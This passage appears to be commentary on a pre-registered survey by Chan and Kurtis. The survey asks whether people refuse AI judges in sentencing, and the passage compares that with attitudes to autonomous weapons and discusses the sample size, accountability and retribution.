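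The people who never switch to the AI judge will be the most informative group. If many people refuse an AI judge that doubles public safety and treats everyone more equally, fear of error can't fully explain why, unless they don't believe the figures. If far fewer refuse when a human authorises each sentence, that would suggest most of them accept a machine's sentence as long as a human judge adopts it. With 375 people in each group, a difference of less than about seven percentage points could be due to chance.

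Comparing attitudes to AI judges and autonomous weapons could help show why people want humans to make such decisions. A judge sentences someone whom a court has found guilty, while a weapon may kill a conscript who has done nothing to deserve it. If people mainly want humans to deliver deserved punishment, they should refuse AI judges more often than autonomous weapons, and the reverse should hold if they mainly want humans to decide whether anyone dies. Neither result would be conclusive, because the two cases differ in many other ways, including how familiar people are with courts and whether a mistake can be corrected.

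Chan and Kurtis also plan to ask about accountability, human dignity and whether machines can be moral agents, which might show why some people would never switch to an AI judge. But the registration lists no measure of retributiveness, so the answers may not show whether these people want a human judge for retribution or for mercy.
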